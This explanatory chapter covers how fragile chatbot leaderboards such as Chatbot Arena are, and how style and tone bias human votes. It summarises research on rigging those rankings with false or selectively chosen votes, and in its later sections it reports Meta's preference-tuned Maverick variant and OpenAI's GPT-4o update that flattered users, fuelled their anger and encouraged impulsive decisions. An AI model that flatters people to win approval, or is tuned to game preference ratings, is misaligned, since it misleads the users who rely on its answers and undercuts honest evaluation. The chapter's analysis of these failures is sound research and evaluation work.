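Another way to test a ranking is to change a few of the votes behind it and see whether the order changes. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the fewest votes whose removal would put a different model first. In one public Chatbot Arena dataset of 57,477 votes on 64 models, removing two votes was enough.

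### How the search works

There are about 1.65 billion ways to remove two votes from 57,477, so nobody can try every combination. Huang, Shen and colleagues instead estimate how hard each vote pulls on the gap between two models, by calculating how the Bradley–Terry scores would shift if that vote counted slightly less. For a given pair of opponents, the pull is proportional to

result − predicted win rate

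where the result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. If a model should win 90% of its votes against a weak opponent, a win pulls its score up with a strength of only 0.1, while a loss pulls it down with a strength of 0.9. Upsets therefore have the most influence.

The method removes the most influential votes, fits the scores again and checks whether the order has reversed. It starts with the models whose scores are closest, and takes under three minutes on a personal computer for about 50,000 votes. The second fit confirms every reversal it reports. The method can miss a smaller set of votes whose removal would also reverse the order, so the numbers in the table are upper limits on how many votes need to be removed.

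| Dataset | Who judged | Removals that changed first place | Share of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | – | 17 of 109,892 | 0.02% |
| Chatbot Arena | A language model | 9 of 49,938 | 0.02% |
| Vision Arena | Visitors | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| WebDev Arena | Visitors | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | Visitors | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
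| MT-bench | A language model | 40 of 2,400 | 1.7% |
| Men's tennis | – | 6 of 278 | 2.2% |
| MT-bench | Experts | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

Nobody votes on who won a basketball game, so careless judging can't be the only reason for such fragile rankings.

Both decisive Chatbot Arena votes went against one of the two GPT-4 versions competing for first place. One voter asked how to package Python code and preferred the answer from Vicuna 13B, a much weaker model. The other asked for C++ projects for a student's CV and preferred the answer from StripedHyena-Nous-7B, which ranked 45th. When Huang, Shen and colleagues had GPT-5.1 compare both pairs of answers, it rated GPT-4's clearly better each time. The voters may have been careless, or may have wanted something different from most people.

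### Why so few votes are enough

The simplest case is two models that have been compared only with each other. If A has won 5,029 of 10,000 votes and B 4,971, A leads by 58. Removing 58 of A's wins produces a tie, as does reversing 29, since each reversal takes a win from A and gives it to B.

| A's lead on Arena's scale | A's wins in 10,000 votes | Removals for a tie | Reversals for a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
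| 2 points | 5,029 | 58 | 29 |
| 15 points | 5,216 | 432 | 216 |
| 222 points | 7,821 | 5,642 | 2,821 |

The removal test therefore largely measures the margin. Huang, Shen and colleagues confirmed this by deleting every battle involving the second-placed model from the Chatbot Arena data. The leader's nearest remaining rival was then further behind, and changing first place took 38 removals instead of two. When they also deleted the models in third to fifth place, it took 63.

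Even 63 votes are only 0.1% of the dataset, but that percentage makes the ranking look more fragile than it is, because with 64 models on the list, most votes have little effect on the leader's rank. An average model took part in about 1,800 battles, and 63 is 3.5% of those.

MT-bench has only six models, so each one takes part in a third of the votes, and the gaps between adjacent models in the ranking are likely to be wider. Huang, Shen and colleagues suggest that its expert judges and 80 carefully written questions made its ranking more robust. The judges are probably not the main reason, because MT-bench was also far more robust than Chatbot Arena when a language model judged both.

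### Chosen votes and random votes

Removing votes at random does much less damage. Huang, Shen and colleagues ran 100 trials on each dataset, removing a random 1% of the votes each time. In the ranking based on Chatbot Arena visitors' votes, the top model stayed the same in 77 trials, although each removed about 575 votes. In all the other datasets, the top model stayed the same in every trial.

A confidence interval describes this kind of random variation, whereas the removal test describes what could happen if the missing votes all favoured the same model. A lead can be statistically significant and still be overturned by removing a small share of the votes. If two equally good models meet n times, chance typically produces a lead of around √n votes, so a lead is statistically significant once it exceeds about 1.96 × √n. That threshold is 196 votes out of 10,000 (2%) and 1,960 out of a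 million (0.2%), so the more votes a site collects, the smaller the share whose removal can overturn a barely significant lead.

Huang, Shen and colleagues repeated the test on ranks based on confidence intervals, where models with overlapping intervals can share first place. Changing which models shared first place required removing 29 votes on Chatbot Arena and 160 on WebDev Arena, more than in the earlier test but still under 2% of the votes.

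A ranking that passes the removal test may still be invalid for people other than the voters, because users who never vote can far outnumber the removed votes. Failing the test is more informative, because almost any selection effect could produce a lead that depends on two votes.

### Adding and reversing votes

Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, extended the search to added and reversed votes. On the same Chatbot Arena data, they changed the top model with five removals, three reversals or nine additions. On MT-bench they needed 92 removals or 46 reversals, the same two-to-one ratio as in the two-model example. No set of additions they tried, up to 5% of the data, changed MT-bench's top model.

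Their searches sometimes needed far more removals than the earlier search, such as 179 instead of 18 on WebDev Arena. The counts are therefore more useful for comparing close and distant models than for ranking websites by their security.

The nine additions worked even when the higher-scoring model won every added battle. Choosing which pairs to add was enough, without anyone having to vote for a worse answer.

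The overall order was much harder to change than first place. Oyarhoseini and colleagues reversed 30 votes, chosen to change the entire Chatbot Arena ranking as much as possible. Kendall's rank correlation with the original order fell only to about 0.985, which means that about 15 of the 2,016 pairs among the 64 models changed order. Removing 30 votes changed the order of about six pairs, and 30 random changes had almost no effect.

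They also applied a stricter test, which required the lower model to move so far ahead that the two confidence intervals no longer overlapped. Reversing one vote was enough to swap the models in 22nd and 23rd place, but meeting the stricter test took 12 reversals. Across datasets, the stricter test required 13 times as many changes as a simple swap, on average.

Deleting a whole model disrupted the ranking more. When Oyarhoseini and colleagues removed the most influential model and all its battles, which made up 6.2% of the votes, 28 of the other models changed rank, one of them by ten places.

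### Careless votes and honest disagreement

In the first of these experiments, reported in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024) replaced 10% of the votes in the same Chatbot Arena dataset with coin flips. Of the three models they followed, Mistral 7B fell from 36th to 41st, Llama 2 13B rose from 39th to 34th, and Llama 2 7B stayed in 21st place.

Coin flips favour no model in the long run, so the five-place moves are probably chance, which would explain why one model rose and another fell. The three models together appeared in less than a tenth of the battles, so each had few votes and its score could shift easily. When Zhao, Rush and Goyal gave the 10% of votes to one of the models instead, that model always rose, with Mistral 7B reaching 29th and Llama 2 7B reaching 17th.

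A site can't easily identify careless voters by their disagreement with others. Zhao, Rush and Goyal asked four computer science students to compare answers to open questions, such as how to improve the education system. Although the students had clear instructions and unlimited time, their agreement was low, between −0.12 and 0.27 on a scale where chance gives 0, depending on which models and which quality they were judging. Zhao, Rush and Goyal call such votes arbitrary but don't want to discard them, because they show that people often have no shared preference between two models.

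### What deliberate rigging could achieve

Other researchers have simulated people who cast false votes to promote a particular model. Arena hides the models' names, but the simulated attackers could often recognise a model from its answers.

Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, worked with Arena's developers and used a copy of about 1.7 million real votes. Their attacker voted only when the chosen model appeared. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, used a similar set of votes but also falsified votes between other models. Because Bradley–Terry scores depend on one another, a rival's false loss to a third model helps the attacker's model. Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, tested both kinds of false vote on a newer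 set of about 100,000 votes covering 55 models.

| Study | Real votes | False votes | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang, Nasr and colleagues | 1.7 million | 696 | From 2nd to 1st place |
| Huang, Nasr and colleagues | 1.7 million | 3,127 | From 5th to 1st place |
| Min and colleagues | 1.7 million | 20,000 | About 10 places up |
| Fleisig and colleagues | 100,000 | Under 2,000 | 2 to 3 places up |
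| Fleisig and colleagues | 100,000 | Up to 10,000 | Up to 20 places up |

The first two figures understate the effort required, because the chosen model appeared in only a small share of battles. Getting the 696 votes would have taken about 45,000 battles, and getting the 3,127 about 206,000. In the main experiments by Min and colleagues, the promoted models started around 92nd place of 129, where a gain of ten places is less impressive than one near the top. Adding another 100,000 votes from ordinary users barely reduced the gain.

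Fleisig and colleagues found that the easiest models to promote sat just below a cluster of others with slightly higher scores, and that the number of false votes needed grows roughly in proportion to the size of the dataset. If it takes 2% of the votes to raise a model two or three places, it would take about 185,000 false votes on a board with 9.2 million. Newly added models are an exception because they have few votes of their own. By the arithmetic for two models, about 17 extra wins would add two points to the score of a model with 2,906 votes, while one with 27,189 would need about 160.

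### Honest votes on chosen prompts

In their experiment most relevant to unrepresentative samples, Fleisig and colleagues used only real votes. They added up to 10,000 copies of battles in the language where a model did best. Reka Core rose from 33rd to 18th place with extra battles in Hungarian, and Llama 3.1 8B from 38th to 23rd with extra battles in Croatian. Choosing prompts by type, such as mathematics or creative writing, moved models by up to 14 places.

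An attacker could do this on purpose, but a new group of Hungarian users would have the same effect without intending it.

Developers could also change the ranking by entering more models. Adding ten copies of a well-chosen existing model raised another model by up to 15 places, for the same reason that a clone can change the winner of a Borda count. Combining the copies with chosen prompts raised one model by 45 places, though only nine of the 55 models rose more than ten places.

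### Defences and what they cost

Zhao, Rush and Goyal report that by late 2024 Arena screened for bots, limited daily votes from each internet address, dropped the most frequently repeated prompts and looked for users with unusual voting patterns. Despite these measures, the researchers were able to submit votes after sending 100 automated prompts to the live site on October 13, 2024. They chose "tie" every time to avoid distorting the ranking.

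There seems to be no publicly confirmed case of anyone rigging a live AI leaderboard. In January 2025, Arena stated in the paper by Huang, Nasr and colleagues that it wasn't aware of any attempts. This is mildly reassuring, although successful rigging would be hard to notice. Fleisig and colleagues deliberately avoided changing the live rankings, so their results show what is possible on stored votes but don't show whether the same methods would get past Arena's current checks.

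Huang, Nasr and colleagues judge defences by how much they would cost an attacker. They estimate that an attack would cost about $440 without defences. If the site rejected repeated prompts, each battle would cost roughly $2.20, so the 45,000 battles needed to move from second to first place would cost about $99,000. Some people might still find that worthwhile. DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November's best AI model* put trading on November's top AI model at about $1.95 million across two betting markets, and a developer could gain much more from the publicity.

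Requiring users to log in would also make the ranking harder to rig. In mid-2025, LMArena still listed optional logins among its plans. Huang, Nasr and colleagues warn that people may use the site differently once they are no longer anonymous, so a login could protect the ranking but also make the voters less representative.

Defences that filter out unusual votes have a similar problem. Min and colleagues tried discarding any vote for a model whose scores implied less than a 30% chance of winning. This reduced the attacker's gain from about ten places to six or seven. But a model with a 78% expected win rate would then never lose, because the filter would discard the honest 22% of votes against it along with the false ones. Checking each user's overall voting pattern is gentler, but it could still flag clinicians or Hungarian speakers whose preferences differ from the crowd's. Attackers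 could also avoid detection by voting in line with the public ranking whenever their own model wasn't involved. Huang, Nasr and colleagues could catch them by publishing slightly inaccurate scores, but this would make the leaderboard less useful to everyone else.

Fleisig and colleagues suggest giving groups of similar prompts equal weight, so that a large number of Hungarian questions would count no more than any other group. The site would still have to decide what counts as a group, and equal weights would be wrong for a population that mostly asks about one thing. They also tested a scoring rule that gives more weight to wins by strong models. Under this rule, the largest gain from entering copies fell from 15 places to eight, but the average gain rose slightly, from 2.74 places to 2.81.

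### Which claims hold up

A two-point lead on Arena's scale survives almost none of these tests. Even with 10,000 direct votes, reversing 29 would erase it. A model's first-place rank is only as secure as its lead over the second-place model, and in the Chatbot Arena dataset that lead depended on two votes.

Broad tiers are much harder to change. In the data that Fleisig and colleagues used, an average model had about 3,600 votes. If 10,000 false votes were spread evenly across all pairs, about 360 would involve the promoted model. They would raise a 50% win rate to 54.5%, a gain of 32 rating points, and the false votes between its rivals would add to this. That much rigging could move a model from tenth place to first on a board like Arena's in November 2026, where 29 points separated the two places. The same model would need about 4,700 false wins, more than all its real votes, to gain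 the 222 points that separated the small IBM model from the leader.

It is safer to claim a model's tier than its rank, because a model in a crowded part of the list can gain 15 places without gaining many points. But even tiers are reliable only if the operators control which models enter and no single kind of prompt floods the site. Breaking both conditions moved one model by 45 places.

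## What happened when developers relied on user approval

In April 2025, treating user approval as a measure of quality caused problems for two companies. Meta advertised a new model using a Chatbot Arena score that a different version had earned. About three weeks later, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update because it flattered users, although users had liked it in tests.

### Meta's two Mavericks

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick on April 5, 2025. Meta's announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), reported an LMArena score of 1417 for "an experimental chat version", which ranked second. The downloadable version ranked 32nd when LMArena added it, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

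LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles for people to read. The model's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted than other models' answers, with frequent emojis. In a statement quoted by the programmer and blogger Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that this was a customised model "to optimize for human preference", and promised to tighten its own rules.

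The old rules contributed to the problem because they did not specifically forbid customised versions, as heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out. The article also notes that Meta had put "Experimental" in the model's name on the site. Meta replied that it tries many versions and that this one was optimised for chat. Its head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, denied that the company had trained on test questions, and blamed the uneven quality people noticed on services that had not yet set the model up properly.

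On a podcast a few weeks later, in remarks quoted by Willison, Mark Zuckerberg said it had been "relatively easy" for his team to tune a version of Maverick that could be near the top, and that the released version had no such tuning. That tuning explains the gap between 2nd and 32nd place better than set-up problems do. Meta also had 27 private variants on the site to choose from before the launch.

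The released model was decent. When it came out, it ranked 15th of 101 models on an index that combines results from many benchmarks and uses no votes, according to Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick*. The two lists contain different models, so 15th and 32nd aren't directly comparable, but neither is close to second.

A better sample of voters, even one that included every chatbot user, would not have prevented this, because the score of 1417 belonged to a model that nobody could download. It is less clear whether the experimental version deserved second place or whether its long, cheerful answers won votes that they shouldn't have.

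### Adjusting the ranking for style

The site already had a tool for this question. In August 2024 LMSYS, the research group then running Chatbot Arena, introduced style control. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes how it adds four terms to the Bradley–Terry formula, one for length and three for formatting (headers, bold text and lists):

log odds that A beats B = (a − b) + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄

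Here a and b are the models' scores, and each z compares the two answers in one battle. For length,

z = (length of A's answer − length of B's answer) / (sum of both lengths)

Dividing by the sum makes the difference proportional. A 20-word difference gives a z of 0.02 for answers of 500 and 520 words, but 0.33 for answers of 20 and 40 words. LMSYS then puts the four measures on a common scale and estimates the scores and the four γs together, so the adjusted scores predict how two models would do if their answers had the same length and formatting.

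Length had by far the largest effect, with a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If one unit on the common scale is one standard deviation, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer gains about 43 points on Arena's scale, which would turn an even contest into a 56% win rate. The same increase in lists adds only about 5 points.

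LMSYS also made the adjustment for length and formatting separately. Several models can share a rank in these results.

| Model | Original rank | Adjusted for length | Adjusted for formatting | Adjusted for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |

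Formatting seems to matter a lot in the fourth column because that fit doesn't control for length. Long answers tend to contain more lists and headers, so the formatting coefficients include some of the effect of length. When LMSYS also controlled for length, the coefficient for lists fell from 0.111 to 0.031.

The two small models, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini, tied with Claude 3.5 Sonnet before the adjustment but fell well behind it afterwards. On hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from second place to a tie for first, while GPT-4o mini fell from fourth to eleventh.

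With style control on, Maverick's experimental version dropped only from second place to fifth. If the same adjustment would have left the released version near 32nd, length and formatting explain little of the gap between the two versions. The experimental version may have been better in other ways, or it may have had a style that style control's four terms didn't measure.

Tone was an obvious candidate. In April 2025 the site's operators added terms for emojis and for five levels of tone, from very negative to very positive, and used a Gemini model to classify the answers. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* reports that the experimental Maverick and Grok 3 fell when the ranking controlled for both style and tone, while Claude 3.7 rose. Very positive answers won 64% of battles against neutral ones. But the fitted coefficients for tone were all between −0.05 and 0.03, and the one for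 emojis was almost zero. Much of that 64% probably came from the length of the very positive answers or from the models that wrote them, and emojis seem to have helped Maverick very little.

### When quality and style can't be separated

If longer answers win partly because they are better, the adjusted score leaves out some quality along with the style. LMSYS admits that this may be the case. For example, an answer to a logic puzzle that shows its working is both longer and more useful than one that doesn't, and the adjustment would take away some of the credit for the working.

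There is also a more basic problem, which can make the adjustment impossible to estimate at all. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, studied it for language models that judge pairs of texts. Suppose each text i has a quality q_i and a fixed trait x_i, such as being long, and that the judge gives c points of credit for the trait:

log odds that A beats B = (q_A − q_B) + c × (x_A − x_B)

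Adding δ × x_i to every text's quality and subtracting δ from c leaves every predicted result the same, because the two changes cancel. The comparisons therefore can't show how much of a text's success is due to quality and how much to the trait.

Suppose model A's answers are always twice as long as model B's, and A wins 60% of the votes. Three explanations fit this result equally well.

| A's win rate if the answers were equally long | Effect of the extra length on A's odds | A's recorded win rate |
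|---|---|---|
| 60% | None | 60% |
| 50% | Multiplied by 1.5 | 60% |
| 40% | Multiplied by 2.25 | 60% |

More votes would only confirm the 60%. Adding a third model with its own fixed length wouldn't help either, because its quality would also be unknown. When Xu, Zeng and colleagues increased the number of comparisons 26-fold, they gained no information about the split.

The software still produces an answer because analysts usually assume that quality is unrelated to the trait. The correction then treats any success associated with length as bias. Xu, Zeng and colleagues tested this on short texts about the Moon, assembled from true and false statements. Half of the texts also contained authoritative phrases that added no content. A small Llama model acting as judge found only 50% of the most accurate texts before the correction and 82% after it. The correction worked because the researchers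 had made length unrelated to accuracy.

On a set of real summaries, where human raters also tended to give longer texts higher scores, the same kind of correction reduced the share of the best summaries found from 52% to 43%, because it removed real quality. In simulations, the correction began to do harm once the correlation between quality and the trait exceeded a threshold, which ranged from 0.22 to 0.60 depending on the set-up. An analyst who has only the comparisons can't tell whether the correlation is above that threshold.

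Xu, Zeng and colleagues suggest two solutions. One is to have trusted judges label a few pairs, and to use the correction only if the corrected results agree with those labels at least as well as the raw results do. The other is to write the same content in a short and a long version. Both versions then have the same quality, so the judge's preference for one directly measures the effect of length.

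### Why Arena can do better, and where it can't

Arena has an advantage over these experiments because each model's answers vary in length. Suppose model A wins 50% of its battles against model B when their answers are equally long, and 60% when A's answer is twice as long. Only the second explanation in the table fits both figures. Arena's votes therefore contain information about the effect of length, and style control uses it.

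But a model writes more when the question requires it or when it has more information to give, and voters may reward the substance of those answers instead of their length. Comparing pairs of equally long answers with pairs of unequal length then partly means comparing different questions.

A trait's effect on votes is even harder to estimate when the trait hardly varies within a model. If a model is cheerful in nearly every answer, its own battles reveal almost nothing about how many votes its cheerfulness wins. The estimate has to come from other models whose tone varies more, on the assumption that a cheerful tone wins the same number of votes for every model. That assumption may not hold, because a cheerful tone might suit one model's jokes but make another model's medical advice seem flippant.

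LMSYS planned to run randomised trials for this reason. A site could show some voters an answer with headings and bold text, and others the same words as plain text. This would measure how many votes the formatting adds, but not whether voters are right to favour it. Headings may, for example, help a nurse find a dose in a long answer.

Replacing the voters with a language model doesn't remove the problem either. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared Arena's voters with six AI judges on up to 5,000 prompts in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*. The voters gave more credit than the judges did for length and for creative, engaging answers, and less for bold text. The differences were not significant for technical prompts, though there might have been too few of those votes to detect them. Maia Polo and colleagues note that many people visit Arena to play, which could explain the voters'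 taste for creativity. If so, part of that taste may be specific to these visitors and part may be common to everyone, and a style adjustment treats both parts the same way.

### The ChatGPT update that users liked

OpenAI ran into trouble by relying on approval from its own users. On April 24 and 25, 2025, it rolled out a new version of GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that Sunday, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

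OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what led to this. After its basic training, the model writes answers to many prompts, and software scores them using several reward signals, such as whether they are correct, safe and likely to please users. Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users.

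OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Ratings can favour agreeable answers, so the new signal probably encouraged flattery. The update also changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations, which in some cases made the flattery worse. OpenAI calls this an early assessment and didn't publish an experiment isolating the effect of the ratings.

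The weight given to each signal can determine which answer wins. Suppose an honest answer scores 8 out of 10 on the main signal and 5 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. If approval has a weight of 20%, the honest answer wins by 7.4 to 6.6. At 50%, the flattering answer wins by 7.5 to 6.5. The flattering answer wins whenever approval's weight is more than one third.

Before launch, OpenAI ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users while others kept the old one. It looked at thumbs ratings, choices between two answers shown side by side, and how people used the product. The results were positive. Most of the company's automated tests were also positive, but none of them was designed to detect flattery before a launch.

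Some of OpenAI's expert testers had noticed that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not identify flattery as the problem, and some were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI put the users' approval ahead of the testers' impressions and launched the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

### Why training makes biased ratings worse

Biased ratings can do more harm in training than in a ranking. A ranking compares finished models, and the bias adds an error to each comparison. Training keeps changing the model in whatever way raises its ratings, including ways that have nothing to do with quality.

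The formula for choosing the best of several private variants gives an idea of the size of this effect. Suppose the candidate answers differ in quality with a standard deviation of τ, and that flattery adds an unrelated difference with a standard deviation of σ to their ratings. When training favours the highest-rated answers, the share of the improvement in ratings that reflects quality is

τ² / (τ² + σ²)

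If quality varies three times as much as flattery, 90% of the improvement is real. Once the model's answers are all about equally good and quality varies only as much as flattery, the share falls to 50%. User ratings may therefore be quite helpful for improving a poor model but become misleading as the model gets better, even if the way users rate doesn't change.

The A/B test was not a reliable way to catch the error because it shared a source of bias with the training. OpenAI had trained the model partly on thumbs ratings and then used thumbs ratings to check the result. If users tend to reward flattery, a more flattering model should do well on such a test.

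### The wrong people or the wrong question

User approval can mislead a developer because the wrong people gave it or because they answered the wrong question. The total error is the sum of the two:

error = (raters' result − all users' result) + (all users' result − the result that matters)

Suppose 60% of the people who compare two versions of a model side by side choose the flattering one. If every user had compared them, 56% would have chosen it, but after using both for a month, only 45% of all users would prefer it. Of the 15-point error, 4 points come from the unrepresentative sample and 11 from asking about a first impression. A representative sample would remove only the 4 points, so the flattering version would still win with 56%.

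A ranking based on that 56% would be valid by the definition used so far, since it is the order the target population gives. But a developer who cares about users' long-term interests shouldn't follow it.

OpenAI's mistake seems to have been mainly of this second kind. It ran the test inside ChatGPT, on the people and tasks the update was for. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI concluded that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time, and it promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Unrepresentative raters may also have contributed, because users who enjoy flattery could be more likely to press the button. OpenAI's accounts don't compare raters with other users, so how much they contributed is unknown.

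The expert testers were a tiny and very unrepresentative group, but they judged whether the model behaved as the company intended, which was closer to what mattered. This is one case seen in hindsight, though, and testers may often sense a problem with an update that turns out to be fine.

The published battles can't show whether Maverick's experimental version gained more from who voted on Arena or from their voting on first impressions. Arena's visitors may enjoy long, enthusiastic answers more than other people do, which could be tested by showing the same answers to a representative panel. It's also possible that nearly everyone enjoys such answers at first and tires of them by the end of the week. Testing that would require people to use both versions for their own work for some time.

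Asking raters a more specific question doesn't always help, because they may still be unable to spot errors. *Style Over Substance* (2025), a study of how people and language models judge answers, found that both rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. Replacing the single overall score with separate scores for qualities such as accuracy made the language models' judgements considerably better, particularly on accuracy, but did not significantly improve those of crowd workers.

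### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI decided that behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, could block a model's launch even when A/B tests looked good. It began adding tests for flattery to its launch process and promised to give more weight to hands-on testing. It also promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

Most of these measures address the wrong question. One of them, an "alpha" phase in which interested users can try some models before launch, brings in another group of volunteers. They could be very useful for discovering unforeseen problems, since one good report is enough to reveal a problem, but their average approval would be weak evidence of everyone else's.

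OpenAI still considers user ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. A developer can read the conversations behind the thumbs-downs and fix the problems it finds without knowing how representative those conversations are, but it would need to know that to estimate the share of satisfied users.

Neither of OpenAI's published accounts includes the share of users who rate answers. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so even if only one in a thousand rated a single answer each week, OpenAI would get 500,000 ratings a week. With that many ratings, nearly all of the error would be bias.

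### When a thumbs-up rate can compare two versions

A developer that meets three conditions can still use thumbs ratings to find out which of two versions users like more at first sight.

A valid comparison of two versions has to assign users to them at random and over the same period. Both versions then get the same mix of people and tasks, and any rise in users' standards affects both. Comparing the default model with one that users picked from a menu doesn't meet this condition.

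The interface also has to be the same for both versions, because a larger rating button or a pop-up asking for feedback in only one of them will change who rates it. A slow answer may also lose votes whatever it contains, so Scale AI includes loading time among the style adjustments in its own ranking. A developer choosing between two complete products may want to count speed, but a developer comparing only how well the models write answers should make both equally fast.

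Finally, satisfied users' likelihood of leaving a rating, relative to that of dissatisfied users, has to be the same for both versions. Random assignment doesn't guarantee this, because the version can affect who leaves a rating. In the following example, flattery makes satisfied users 30% more likely to leave a thumbs-up.

| | Old version | Flattering version |
|---|---|---|
| Users satisfied with the answer | 75% | 72% |
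| Satisfied users who rate | 1.0% | 1.3% |
| Dissatisfied users who rate | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Thumbs-ups per 1,000 answers | 7.5 | 9.4 |
| Thumbs-downs per 1,000 answers | 5.0 | 5.6 |
| Share of ratings that are thumbs-ups | 60% | 63% |

The flattering version satisfies fewer users but gets a higher share of thumbs-ups. The ranking reverses once its satisfied users are about 17% more likely to rate, which seems quite possible for a version designed to make people feel good.

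The developer can see the last three rows but not the first three. The flattering version gets more thumbs-downs per 1,000 answers as well as more thumbs-ups, which the share alone wouldn't show. Total ratings also rise by a fifth, from 12.5 to 15 per 1,000 answers. Neither figure proves that the order is wrong, but either would be a good reason to ask a random sample of users directly and try to get replies from nearly all of them.

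Even a fair comparison needs a lot of traffic. A difference between 60% and 62% approval becomes statistically significant at about 4,600 ratings per version. If users rate 1.25% of answers, collecting that many ratings takes about 370,000 answers from each version.

A longer test would capture more than first impressions, but it can create its own selection effect. Suppose 72% of users are satisfied with a version, and 10%, all of them dissatisfied, stop using the product during the test. Of the users who remain, 80% are satisfied. The developer should therefore also count how many people leave each version, and ask some of them why.

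An average can also hide serious harm to a few people. OpenAI said one of its biggest lessons was that many people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. If a flattering version seriously harmed one user in 10,000, a test with 10,000 users would include about one such person, whose thumbs-down would not visibly change the average. The same rate would mean 50,000 people harmed among 500 million weekly users.
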